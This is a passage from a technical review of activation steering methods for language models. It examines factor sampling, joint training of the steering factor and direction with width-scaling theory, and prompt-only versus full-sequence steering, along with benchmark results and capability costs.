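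Raising the factor after training doesn't fully make up for this. Gradient descent finds a direction that lowers the loss at the factor used in training, and a model's response to strong steering isn't just a larger version of its response to weak steering. Bao and colleagues note that vectors trained at a factor of 1 usually steer best at about 1.

### Drawing a random factor at each step

In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues introduced factor sampling to make training more reliable. The program starts with a direction v made of small random numbers and repeats these steps:

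1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Draw a factor α at random from a fixed list, such as 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20.
3. Add αv to the activations and compute the loss.
4. Update v, and discard α.

The same direction therefore has to work at steering strengths that differ tenfold. This may also make the later search less sensitive to the exact factor chosen, because training covered most of the strengths the search will try.

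The list of factors has to suit the model, because activations have a typical length that depends on the layer, and adding a far shorter vector has little effect. Wu and colleagues found that the learned directions had lengths of about 20 to 30 across their training settings, and they chose factors that would make the length of αv roughly match the typical length of an activation. For example, if activations had a length of 300, a direction of length 25 would need a factor of 12 to match them. With a factor of 1, the direction would have to grow to a length of 300, which would take many more training steps or a much higher learning rate.

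Wu and colleagues compared tuning runs with and without sampled steering factors. Scores varied much more between runs without sampling. This is good evidence that sampling makes the other training settings easier to choose, but weaker evidence that it raises the best score a vector can reach.

Random variation in the factors may matter less than their size. Bao and colleagues learned one factor together with the direction, using the same loss and no random draws. This scored 0.736 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.821 on Gemma-2-9B, both higher than the scores with sampling.

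A badly chosen list can also ruin the vectors. For Qwen2.5-32B, Bao and colleagues tried two lists of ten factors:

| Factors during training | Language-modelling loss | RePS loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 200 | 0.798 | 0.947 |
| 60 to 600 | about 0.406 | about 0.555 |

Tripling the factors lowered the score by between two fifths and a half. Bao and colleagues attribute the drop to unstable training. At the learning rate of 0.08 they chose for the first list, a single step can move each entry of αv by up to about 16 when α is 200. When α is 600, the same step can move each entry by up to about 48, so the vector can easily overshoot. Factor sampling therefore replaces one sensitive setting with another. A developer has to find a good list only once for each model and layer, but still has to search for a steering factor for each concept.

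### Ways to avoid a search for each concept

The length of a difference-in-means vector is the distance between the average activations with and without the concept, which gives the vector a natural strength. Bao and colleagues note that some researchers simply add it at a factor of 1. AxBench doesn't show how well this works, because Wu and colleagues rescaled these vectors to length 1 and then searched for the steering factor.

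A developer can also set the strength from the direction's effect on the output probabilities. This effect is hard to predict when the developer adds a vector near the middle of a model, because many later layers transform it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, Steerling-8B, in which the effect is much easier to calculate because the model represents concepts as directions that it adds just before the final step. The researchers built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts to label the training text.

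In the final step, a token's score is the dot product h·w, where w is the token's weight vector. Adding αv to h raises that score by α(v·w), which multiplies the token's odds by e^(α(v·w)) if the other tokens' scores stay the same. Suppose v·w is 0.5 for "casino" and 0 for every other token, and a developer wants to raise the probability of "casino" from 0.001 to 0.1. The odds must rise by a factor of 111, so α = ln(111)/0.5, or about 9.4. The developer can calculate this without generating answers or using a judge.

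The developer must still choose the target probability for such a rule, and the best target could differ between concepts. Even if the model is likely to write "casino" next, it may not produce a good answer that works gambling into a cake recipe. For ordinary models, a developer could add the vector at several strengths and measure the change in probabilities directly, much as Arad and colleagues did at a single strength to select sparse autoencoder features. This would take a few passes through the model instead of 70 generated answers.

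Other rules change the strength from token to token. One variant of clamping raises a token's component along the direction only if that component is below the target, so tokens that already express the concept strongly are left unchanged. Wu and colleagues tested this variant with sparse autoencoder directions, and its average score was 0.090, almost the same as ordinary clamping.

The RePS paper also tried a rule of this kind, learning a separate steering strength for each token. Wu and colleagues tried this because they suspected that steering every token equally was hurting the instruct and fluency scores. They also tried picking each token's factor from a short list, following a fixed schedule (such as stopping the steering after a set number of tokens or changing its strength gradually), and adding the vector only when a probe found too little of the concept. Adding random noise to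 the direction helped slightly, but the overall gains from these methods were negligible.

These were small exploratory tests, and the paper gives no scores for them. They were also meant to raise concept-steering scores, whereas the main purpose of adjusting the strength can be to protect the model's other abilities. Bao and colleagues cite a method by Ferrando and colleagues (2025) that adjusts the factor at each token for that reason. Bao and colleagues object that this requires at least one extra dot product per token, which takes more computation than adding the vector. But for Llama-2-7B, a dot product takes about 8,000 operations, while their own formulas give about 13 billion for running one token through the model. The extra computation is therefore a weak reason to reject per-token rules, weaker than the lack of a clear benefit for inducing concepts.

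## Training the direction and the factor together

In joint training, gradient descent adjusts both the steering factor α and the direction v at every step. The developer then uses the final pair without searching for a factor afterward. Bao and colleagues developed the method to avoid generating the 140 answers per concept that factor selection requires in AxBench.

Training the direction and the factor α together doesn't work with arbitrary settings, and neither did training the direction alone with α fixed at 1. In *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (2026), a post on the blog colored-dye, Bao explains that a steering vector adds the same numbers to every activation, so it can't make up for a poor starting point as LoReFT can. But a vector v with α fixed at 1 can reach every value of αv that one with α fixed at 96 can.

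Slow growth of αv seems a better explanation. With α = 1 and a learning rate of 0.04, Adam can move each entry of αv by at most about 2.9 in 72 steps. One of Bao and colleagues' successful runs moves each entry of αv by 3.8 in the first step.

Bao and colleagues chose the starting values and learning rates using scaling theory, which describes how training changes as a network gets wider. They adapted the analysis in *LoRA+* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024), which covers the two small matrices that LoRA trains. LoRA multiplies those matrices together, much as steering multiplies α by v.

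### Orders of growth

Scaling theory describes how each quantity grows with the model's width n, ignoring constant multipliers. A quantity is Θ(nᵃ) if, for large n, it stays between two fixed positive multiples of nᵃ. For example, a number that always lies between 2√n and 3√n is Θ(√n). A quantity that is Θ(1) neither grows without limit nor shrinks towards zero as the model gets wider.

Bao and colleagues write γ[x] for the exponent a, so γ[√n] = ½. For a vector, γ is the exponent of the typical (root mean square) size of its entries. A vector of length 1 has entries of typical size 1/√n, so its exponent is −½.

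The derivation uses two rules:

- Multiplying quantities adds their exponents: γ[xy] = γ[x] + γ[y].
- Adding quantities keeps the larger exponent: γ[x + y] = max(γ[x], γ[y]), unless x and y cancel.

If α = 2√n and v has length 1, the entries of αv scale as n^(½ − ½) = n⁰, so their typical size is 2 at any width n.

### Deriving the learning rates

Suppose one training step changes α by Δα and v by Δv. The new product is (α + Δα)(v + Δv), so the change in αv has three parts:

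Δ(αv) = Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv.

The first part comes from changing the factor alone, the second from changing the direction alone, and the third from changing both.

Bao and colleagues set two conditions. The stability condition is that the entries of αv stay Θ(1) throughout training. They assume that the entries of the model's activations are Θ(1) too, so the vector neither overwhelms the activations nor becomes negligible as the model gets wider. In exponents:

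(1) γ[α] + γ[v] = 0.

The efficiency condition is that each of the three parts is also Θ(1). If the first part shrank to zero as width increased, for example, a very wide model would train as though α were fixed.

The sizes of Δα and Δv depend on the optimiser. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so each step is about as large as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If η_α and η_v are the two learning rates, then γ[Δα] = γ[η_α] and γ[Δv] = γ[η_v], and the efficiency condition becomes:

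(2) γ[η_α] + γ[v] = 0

(3) γ[α] + γ[η_v] = 0

(4) γ[η_α] + γ[η_v] = 0

Line 4 also follows from the other three, by adding lines 2 and 3 and subtracting line 1. It means that η_α × η_v = Θ(1), so if one learning rate grows as some power of the width, the other must shrink by the same power. The two rates are reciprocals only in how they scale, so their product need not be 1. Rates of 1.0 and 0.04 are acceptable as long as their product stays at about 0.04 at other widths.

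The conditions also limit the starting values, α₀ and v₀. After a few steps, v is v₀ plus the sum of those steps, so γ[v] = max(γ[v₀], γ[η_v]). Lines 2 and 4 together require γ[v] = γ[η_v], so γ[v₀] ≤ γ[η_v]. The same reasoning gives γ[α₀] ≤ γ[η_α].

Bao and colleagues reach the same conditions for clamping. When they expand the change in the clamping term, they leave out two of its three parts, but those parts are also Θ(1) after the first step, so the conclusion holds.

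### One exponent left to choose

These conditions leave one exponent free, so the two learning rates could be any pair whose product is Θ(1). For example, both could be Θ(1), or the factor's could be Θ(√n) and the direction's Θ(1/√n).

Bao and colleagues choose v₀ by Kaiming initialisation, a standard way to set random starting weights. Each entry of v₀ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance λ/n, so γ[v₀] = −½. They then treat the two inequalities as equalities. The direction's learning rate becomes Θ(1/√n), the factor's becomes Θ(√n), and α starts at β√n. The derivation doesn't give values for λ and β, so they tune both by trial and error.

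Replacing the inequalities with equalities is reasonable. At the first step v is still v₀, so line 2 holds there only if γ[v₀] = γ[η_v], and line 3 likewise requires γ[α₀] = γ[η_α]. The inequalities alone would also allow α and v both to start at zero, and then neither would train, because the gradient for each contains the other as a multiplier. Hayou and colleagues note the same problem for LoRA's two matrices.

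The choice of −½ as the exponent for v has no effect on the trained vector. Suppose a developer multiplies α₀ and η_α by 10 and divides v₀ and η_v by 10. The product αv starts at the same value. Adam's steps don't depend on the scale of the gradients, so every change in α is 10 times as large, every change in v is a tenth as large, and αv follows the same path. (This ignores a tiny constant that Adam uses to avoid dividing by zero.) The same argument works with a power of n in place of 10, and rescaling by a power of n changes one choice of exponent into another.

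One of the four settings β, λ, η_α and η_v is therefore redundant. A developer could fix λ at 1 and still produce every training path by varying the other three.

The same argument weakens Bao and colleagues' case for splitting αv. They point out that a program could train the product directly, but they consider the theory little practical help in that case, because it implies only that the product's starting entries and learning rate should be Θ(1). Their rules for α and v look more informative because they contain powers of √n, but they amount to the same requirement that the entries of αv start at a size, and change at a rate, that doesn't depend on the width.

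The theory gives a stronger result for LoRA. LoRA's matrix A sums over all n entries of an activation, while its matrix B does not. Hayou and colleagues showed that training can't be efficient if both matrices have the same learning rate, and that B's rate should be on the order of n times A's. For steering vectors, the theory allows equal learning rates and doesn't by itself give a reason to use a higher rate for the factor. That advice is based on Kaiming initialisation and experiments.

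### The algorithm

Joint training for one concept works as follows:

1. Draw each entry of v from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance λ/n.
2. Set α to β√n.
3. Take a batch of training examples, add αv to the activations and compute the loss.
4. Compute the gradients for α and v, and pass both to Adam.
5. Update α with learning rate η_α and v with learning rate η_v.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for a set number of steps, and keep the final α and v.

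The procedure works with any loss that can train a steering vector. Bao and colleagues tried the language-modelling loss and a preference loss (the positive term of RePS).

### The first step on Gemma-2-2B

Gemma-2-2B has a width of 2,304, so √n = 48. For full-sequence steering with the language-modelling loss, Bao and colleagues chose β = 2, λ = 1, a factor learning rate of 1.0 and a direction learning rate of 0.04.

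The factor α starts at 2 × 48 = 96. The entries of v have a typical size of 1/48, so the length of v is close to 1. The entries of αv therefore have a typical size of 2, and its length is about 96.

Adam's first step moves every trained number up or down by its full learning rate. The factor becomes 95 or 97, and each entry of v changes by 0.04. The first column below gives the size of each part of the change in αv, per entry. The other columns repeat the calculation for an imaginary model four times as wide, first with the learning rates scaled as the theory requires and then with the original rates:

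| | Width 2,304 | Width 9,216, scaled rates | Width 9,216, original rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor learning rate | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Direction learning rate | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Starting α | 96 | 192 | 192 |
| Typical starting entry of v | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Part from the factor, Δα·v | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Part from the direction, α·Δv | 3.84 | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Part from both, Δα·Δv | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

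Scaling the rates keeps each of the three parts the same size at the larger width, as the efficiency condition requires. But the direction's part is about 184 times the factor's at both widths. The theory determines only how each part scales with width, so training can count as efficient even when one part is much larger than the others.

The first step is also larger than the starting entries of αv. It increases the length of αv from about 96 to about 208, and after that step the gradient contributes more to the vector than the random start does.

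The gap narrows slightly as v gets longer. Most of the full-sequence directions that Bao and colleagues trained have lengths below 10. Even at a length of 10, changing α by 1 would change each entry of αv by about 0.21, far less than 3.84.

### How well the premises hold

The theory describes what happens as width goes to infinity while the number of layers and training steps stays fixed. Bao and colleagues argue that it is useful at widths of about 2,000 and above. The main difficulty is that other differences between real models can easily hide the effect of width. For example, Gemma-3-12B is only slightly wider than Gemma-2-9B (3,840 against 3,584), but Wu and colleagues used steering factors about ten times as large for it.

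Hayou and colleagues' experiments with LoRA show how much the constants matter. In their theory, the ratio of B's learning rate to A's should grow in proportion to the width. On RoBERTa-base, with a width of 768, the best ratio was about 16 with one way of initialising the matrices and 4 to 8 with the other. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama, more than five times as wide, it was only about 2 to 4. They attribute the differences to constants that depend on the model and the task and are generally impossible to calculate. The theory was still useful, because giving B the higher rate improved accuracy by 1–2% and made training up to twice as fast.

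Bao and colleagues' experiments don't test their scaling rule. Their three models have widths of 2,304, 3,584 and 5,120, so under the rule the factor's learning rate should be only 1.5 times as high for the widest model as for the narrowest. For every model they searched the rates 0.1, 1, 10 and 20, which are too far apart to reveal such a change. The rates they chose for full-sequence vectors fell as the models got wider.

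The assumption about Adam is accurate at the first step but less so later. If the gradient for α keeps changing sign from batch to batch, successive gradients partly cancel in Adam's running average, and α moves by much less than its learning rate. This affects the exponents only if the amount of cancellation depends on the width. The assumption is in one respect safer for steering vectors than for LoRA, because αv doesn't depend on the activations, whereas Hayou and colleagues also had to assume that the gradients for A line up with the activations that A multiplies.

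The starting values can affect training in ways that exponents don't capture. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) compares starting A at random values and B at zero with the reverse. The product starts at zero either way, but the first choice allows larger learning rates and more efficient learning, while causing some instability inside the network. For a steering vector, how a given starting αv is split between α and v matters only if the learning rates don't change with the split.

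### The grid search on ten concepts

To find good constants, Bao and colleagues trained vectors for ten AxBench concepts on each of their three models. They fixed the direction's learning rate at 0.04 and trained for 36 steps. They then varied the factor's learning rate, β, and λ, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

Small changes in these settings had large effects on the scores. The best results for both full-sequence and prompt-only vectors came with β above 1 and a factor learning rate above 0.04, and Bao and colleagues conclude that moderately high values of both are necessary for the best performance. Full-sequence vectors worked well over a narrower range of factor learning rates than prompt-only vectors. Raising λ from 1 to 8, which makes the starting direction about 2.8 times as long, helped prompt-only vectors in most cases but didn't improve full-sequence ones.

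That conclusion depends partly on how they measured performance. In this experiment they compared settings by concept score alone, because AxBench's training answers show the model how to express a concept but not how to balance it against the instruction. Leaving out the instruct score tends to favour settings that produce a strong push. The best full-sequence vectors had concept scores of 0.97 on Gemma-2-2B, 1.17 on Gemma-2-9B and 1.27 on Qwen2.5-32B. The best overall scores, which came from separately chosen settings, were 0.65, 0.86 and 0.93. Both sets of scores are slightly inflated, since each score is the highest from a grid.

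### How far the factor moves in practice

For the main evaluation, Bao and colleagues chose settings by overall score instead, using the same three development concepts as the RePS paper. Their choices for full-sequence vectors are below. The last column gives the furthest that α could move if every step went in the same direction at the full learning rate:

| Model and loss | β | Starting α | Factor learning rate | Steps | Furthest α could move |
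|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, language modelling | 2 | 96 | 1.0 | 72 | 72 (75%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, preference | 2 | 96 | 0.1 | 144 | 14 (15%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, language modelling | 2 | 120 | 0.1 | 108 | 11 (9%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, preference | 2 | 120 | 0.1 | 144 | 14 (12%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, language modelling | 1 | 72 | 0.1 | 144 | 14 (20%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, preference | 1 | 72 | 0.01 | 288 | 3 (4%) |

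These choices don't fit the advice from the ten-concept experiment well. On Qwen2.5-32B, β is 1 for both losses, the lowest value tried. Four of the six factor learning rates are 0.1, the lowest value in the published grid, so even lower rates might have worked as well. Another is 0.01, which isn't in that grid and is below the direction's learning rate of 0.04, contrary to the advice that the factor's rate should be higher. Either the published grid is incomplete or one of the two entries is a mistake. The advice fits prompt-only vectors better, since five of their six factor learning rates are 10 or 20.

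In five of the six rows, α can't change by more than about a fifth of its starting value. Consistent with this, Bao and colleagues found that the full-sequence factors varied little between concepts, except on Gemma-2-2B. Any adjustment of the strength to the concept must therefore come mostly from the length of v.

For most full-sequence vectors, joint training is thus close to training a direction at a fixed factor of about 70 to 120, so much of its benefit over fixing α at 1 may come from the faster growth of αv. The ten-concept experiment suggests that learning α also helps, at least with the concept score. Researchers could measure that benefit on the overall score by freezing α at β√n and training only v, with all other settings unchanged. Bao and colleagues' main comparison includes vectors with α fixed at 1 but none with α fixed at 96.

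### Scores for full-sequence vectors

The main evaluation compares joint training with factor sampling followed by factor selection. It covers 500 concepts on each Gemma model and 100 on Qwen2.5-32B. The last column is the approximate standard error of the gap if the two methods' scores were independent:

| Loss and model | Sampling and selection | Joint training | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
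| Language modelling, Gemma-2-2B | 0.663 | 0.736 | +0.073 | 0.024 |
| Language modelling, Gemma-2-9B | 0.788 | 0.821 | +0.033 | 0.024 |
| Language modelling, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.798 | 0.919 | +0.121 | 0.052 |
| Preference, Gemma-2-2B | 0.756 | 0.769 | +0.013 | 0.023 |
| Preference, Gemma-2-9B | 0.892 | 0.886 | −0.006 | 0.023 |
| Preference, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.947 | 0.982 | +0.035 | 0.049 |

Only the gaps for the language-modelling loss on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B exceed twice their standard error. The 0.033 gap on Gemma-2-9B would come close if both methods scored low on the same concepts, but the choice of instructions for the search also adds noise. None of the gaps for the preference loss is distinguishable from chance. On Gemma-2-9B, joint training's deficit of 0.006 becomes a lead of 0.009 when it is compared with the RePS vectors' average of 0.877 over ten random splits.

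Differences in tuning make the two clear gaps less convincing. The grid for joint training on the Gemma models has 192 combinations of settings, while Wu and colleagues tuned each of their vectors with 72 runs. For Qwen2.5-32B, Bao and colleagues had to tune the baseline themselves, and they acknowledge that their settings might not be the best. The largest gap in the table could therefore shrink with a better-tuned baseline.

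The preference rows also compare slightly different losses, because only the sampled vectors use RePS's negative term.

The results better support a more modest claim, that joint training does about as well as a search. Joint training compared least favourably on Gemma-2-9B with the preference loss, but even there the gap of −0.006 and its standard error make a true deficit of more than about 0.05 unlikely. A vector that scores about the same without a search is still useful.

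Bao and colleagues give both fair and oracle scores for three of the searched vectors, and joint training falls between them each time:

| Loss and model | Fair score | Joint training | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, Gemma-2-9B | 0.877 | 0.886 | 1.022 |
| Language modelling, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.798 | 0.919 | 0.952 |
| Preference, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.947 | 0.982 | 1.138 |

A more careful search should also give a result between the two scores, so joint training may do better partly because it avoids the mistakes of a search based on five answers per factor. A direct test would be to train vectors jointly and then search for a better factor for each one. If the search did not improve results on new instructions, the learned strength would be about right.

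Joint training doesn't make results more consistent across concepts, so a developer still can't assume that a new vector works. Prompting still scored higher than full-sequence vectors on the two larger models. Bao and colleagues got their highest scores with jointly trained vectors added at only four prompt tokens.

### Whether the search is really unnecessary

Joint training removes the need to search for a factor for each concept, but a developer still has to tune β, λ, the two learning rates and the length of training. Bao and colleagues say this tuning is needed only once for each layer of a model. Their settings differ between losses and between full-sequence and prompt-only steering. On Gemma-2-2B, they used a factor learning rate of 1.0 with the language-modelling loss and 0.1 with the preference loss. A developer who changes the model, layer, loss or type of steering may have to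 tune again.

A search also tests the steered answers directly, which training can't do. The loss falls as the 72 target answers become more likely, and has no separate terms for following new instructions or staying fluent. A developer who wants a subtler or stronger effect than those answers show would still have to adjust α by hand. But checking a jointly trained vector takes far fewer answers than a search, because it has only one learned factor. Ten answers at that factor would usually be enough to catch a complete failure.

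Bao and colleagues estimate that joint training makes up for its extra tuning after about 55 vectors. They count five settings to tune for joint training and four for factor sampling, with up to four values for each. Trying every combination takes 4⁵ = 1,024 runs for joint training and 4⁴ = 256 for factor sampling, a difference of 768. Joint training avoids factor selection, which tries 14 factors for every new vector, and 768 / 14 is about 55.

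This calculation assumes that a training run takes as long as trying one factor. Trying a factor means generating and judging ten answers with a finished vector, whereas a training run means making a new vector and then testing it. On Gemma-2-2B, Bao and colleagues trained each vector in about 1.5 minutes with the language-modelling loss and up to 8 minutes with the preference loss. The search in the RePS paper took up to 5 minutes, or about 20 seconds per factor. A training run therefore takes roughly 4 to 22 times as long as trying a factor.

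Each combination of settings also requires three vectors, one for each development concept. On the other hand, 768 overstates the number of extra combinations. Bao and colleagues' grid for the Gemma models has 192 combinations, only 120 more than the 72 runs in the RePS paper. If each search takes 5 minutes, the number of vectors needed to recover the extra training time is roughly:

| Extra combinations | Training takes 1.5 minutes | Training takes 8 minutes |
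|---|---|---|
| 768, from the estimate | 690 | 3,700 |
| 120, from the actual grids | 110 | 580 |

These figures are rough because the times come from different hardware and exclude the time spent testing the vectors during tuning. Even so, the method seems to save time overall only after hundreds of vectors, rather than after 55. It would suit a developer who wants vectors for many concepts, but not one who wants a few vectors for a new model.

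Bao and colleagues tuned the training settings for the three models in their experiments and published both the settings and the trained vectors. A developer who uses one of these models at the same layer can train a vector for a new concept with the published settings, without repeating the tuning.

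## Which tokens receive the vector and what steering costs the model

A developer with a trained vector must choose which tokens receive it. Full-sequence steering adds the vector to every token in the prompt and the answer. Full-prompt steering adds it to every prompt token but no generated tokens. Prompt-only steering adds it to just a few prompt tokens, usually some at the start and some at the end.

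Bao and colleagues argue that prompt-only steering expresses concepts well and damages the model's other abilities less than full-sequence steering. The claim about damage is harder to judge, because a vector that does less damage may be steering less.

### How four tokens can shape a whole answer

In the version that Bao and colleagues favour, the four tokens are the first two and the last two of the prompt. All four belong to the fixed template that chat models wrap around each user's request. In Gemma 2, the template opens with a start-of-text marker and a start-of-turn marker, and ends with the word "model" and a line break.

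Suppose a developer adds the vector at these four tokens after layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. From layer 11 onwards, the model computes a key and a value from each token's activation and stores both in the KV cache. To generate a token of the answer, an attention head compares the current token's query with every stored key, converts the matches into weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to add up the values. Steering changes the keys, and therefore the weights, as well as the values. If the weights stayed fixed at 0.1 for each of the four tokens and steering shifted each of their values by d, the head's output would shift by 0.4d. Steering affects attention in this way for every token of the answer and in every later layer, even though the developer added the vector only during prefill.

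Steering the last prompt token also affects the answer more directly, because the model predicts the answer's first token from the last prompt token's final activation, which already includes the effect of the steering vector.

A model processes each token without access to later ones, so the two opening tokens have the same activations in every prompt, and steering changes their keys and values in the same way each time. The instruction tokens can then attend to these changed keys and values. The closing tokens come after the instruction, so they influence only the answer.

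On colored-dye, Bao compared a prompt-only vector with rank-1 LoReFT, whose change to an activation can depend on that activation. For the one concept tested, the two had almost identical training losses, and their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. Bao attributes this to template tokens having nearly the same activations in every prompt, so that LoReFT's change barely varies. If so, rank-1 LoReFT should overfit no more than a vector does, which is hard to reconcile with the overfitting that Bao and colleagues report for it.

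Template tokens also seem to matter for fine-tuned models. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) found that the behaviours a model learns from narrow fine-tuning are located at the tokens of the system prompt, the chat template and the end of the prompt.

A developer can also edit the cache directly. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) adds vectors to a prompt token's stored keys and values once, after prefill. The paper argues that this avoids a build-up in ordinary steering, where each new token is steered and also draws on earlier steered tokens. When Bao and colleagues tried the method on ten concepts with Qwen2.5-32B, it scored only 0.180. They didn't tune its strength, and it computes its vectors without gradient descent, so the low score may have little to do with where the vectors are added. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) steers only the values, because stored keys already encode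 each token's position and adding to them is destructive. Prompt-only steering avoids this problem because the model computes the keys from the altered activations.

A steering vector has to be stronger when it is added to fewer tokens. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the largest factors its experiments used for difference-in-means vectors on a Gemma model: 3 for all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens and 50 for the last prompt token alone. Bao and colleagues' prompt-only directions had lengths of 10 to 40, while most of their full-sequence directions were shorter than 10. The two kinds of direction had cosine similarities below 0.25 for the same concept, so a developer can't expect a good full-sequence vector to work when added at only four tokens.

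### Which positions work best

To compare positions, Bao and colleagues trained vectors for ten concepts on each of three models, with prompts that averaged 13 to 21 tokens. They tried several training settings for each position and averaged over three random seeds. The table gives each model's best overall score and best concept score for selected positions. The two scores can come from different settings.

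| Tokens steered | Overall, Gemma-2-2B | Overall, Gemma-2-9B | Overall, Qwen2.5-32B | Concept, Gemma-2-2B | Concept, Gemma-2-9B | Concept, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 and last 2 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| First 4 and last 4 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| First 1 and last 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Last 4 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
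| First 4 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Full sequence | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.27 |
| Full prompt | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 1.58 |

Full-prompt steering has the highest concept score on every model, even though it doesn't steer the generated tokens. Evidently, a model doesn't need to be steered at each new token to sustain a concept. But full-prompt steering has low overall scores, probably because it alters the tokens that carry the user's request. Bao and colleagues suggest that it shifts the model's attention from the instruction to the concept.

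Steering only the first four tokens produces the weakest concept scores in the table. The paper attributes this to later tokens attending little to most of the opening template. The closing tokens come immediately before the answer and have more influence on it.

Applying the vector to the first two and last two tokens gave the best overall score on all three models, but ten concepts are too few to separate the closest options. The standard deviation across concepts is typically 0.37, so the standard error of an average is about 0.12. Using one, two or four tokens at each end changes the score by at most 0.06. The lead over full-sequence steering is 0.05 and 0.06 on the Gemma models and 0.23 on Qwen2.5-32B, and only the last exceeds the standard error.

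### Scores on the full benchmark

Bao and colleagues then used the two-plus-two version on AxBench, with 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen2.5-32B. Both kinds of vector in this comparison use joint training:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Full-sequence, language-modelling loss | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Prompt-only, language-modelling loss | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
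| Full-sequence, preference loss | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Prompt-only, preference loss | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

Prompt-only steering scores higher than full-sequence steering in all six comparisons. On the Gemma models, the gaps are between 0.019 and 0.038, with standard errors of about 0.024 if the scores are independent, so none of these gaps is convincing on its own. On Qwen2.5-32B, the gaps are 0.130 and 0.120, about two and a half times their standard errors.

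Whether the best prompt-only vectors beat prompting depends on the model. They clearly beat it on Gemma-2-2B, by 0.105, and clearly trail it on Gemma-2-9B, by 0.170. Their lead of 0.042 on Qwen2.5-32B is about one standard error, too small to show that they are better. Bao and colleagues would have needed about 390 concepts instead of 100, or a correlation of about 0.8 between the two methods' scores, for a lead of that size to reach two standard errors.

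Of the ten concepts on which a prompt-only vector scored lowest on Gemma-2-2B, eight are about code and two are about mathematics, although most of the benchmark's concepts are about ordinary text.

Prompt-only vectors also did better than full-sequence vectors at question answering. On colored-dye, Bao trained vectors at every layer of Llama-7B to answer questions from the BoolQ test. Accuracy was 38% without steering, 56% with full-sequence vectors, 63% with prompt-only vectors and 68.9% with LoRA. Bao suspects that the vectors mainly taught the model the expected answer format and added little knowledge.

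### Fluent answers can still be wrong

Fluency is separate from capability, which is whether the model can still do things such as solve a problem or recall a fact. None of AxBench's three grades tests capability.

colored-dye gives an example in which a user asks about Rolf Dobelli's book *The Art of Thinking Clearly* while a vector for video and multimedia content is active. With full-sequence steering, the model wrote readable sentences about the videos and interactive elements inside the book, which a printed book can't contain. With prompt-only steering, it described the book as a basis for videos about common fallacies, which is at least possible.

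Bao and colleagues tested capability with shortened versions of two standard tests. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Each prompt included five worked examples. The results below are averages over 50 concepts, with vectors trained on the language-modelling loss:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K / MMLU | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K / MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B, GSM8K / MMLU |
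|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0% / 54.0% | 93.0% / 74.0% | 97.0% / 74.0% |
| Prompting | 61.0% / 53.7% | 88.6% / 62.1% | 93.4% / 63.8% |
| Full-sequence | 10.7% / 41.5% | 8.6% / 54.2% | 6.6% / 41.1% |
| Prompt-only | 50.5% / 52.9% | 68.4% / 55.4% | 78.2% / 58.4% |

Full-sequence steering nearly eliminates the model's ability to solve the arithmetic problems, but the fluency grade barely reflects this. On Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy was 6.6% with full-sequence steering and 78.2% with prompt-only steering, while the judge's average fluency grades for the solutions were 1.190 and 1.284.

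MMLU shows a smaller and less regular difference. On Gemma-2-9B, prompt-only steering is only 1.2 points ahead with this loss, though it is 15 points ahead with the preference loss. Arithmetic may suffer more because one mistake makes the whole solution wrong. Suppose a problem takes eight steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 92% of such problems. At 95% per step it solves 66%, and at 75% it solves 10%. These invented rates roughly reproduce Gemma-2-9B's arithmetic results, but some of the real failures probably came from answers that abandoned the problem.

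Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss serious damage. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from traits such as sycophancy. In one condition, Raj chose steering strengths to limit the loss on three multiple-choice tests to 3 percentage points. Accuracy on 64 GSM8K problems still fell by an average of 10.24 points, although only 14 of the 56 vector settings individually showed a clear drop.

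The loss of capability also depends on the form of the intervention. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), three ways of steering a model towards honesty lowered its MMLU score by about 3, 13 and 16 points.

Steering fewer tokens can also improve fluency more than it improves the quality of the answers. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), steering Llama-3.1-8B against toxicity at every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 48.6. Steering only a fifth of the tokens kept perplexity to 27.2 and removed most of the repetition. But under one AI judge, these answers won only 39.6% of comparisons, compared with 38.4% when every token was steered.

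### A correct program marked wrong

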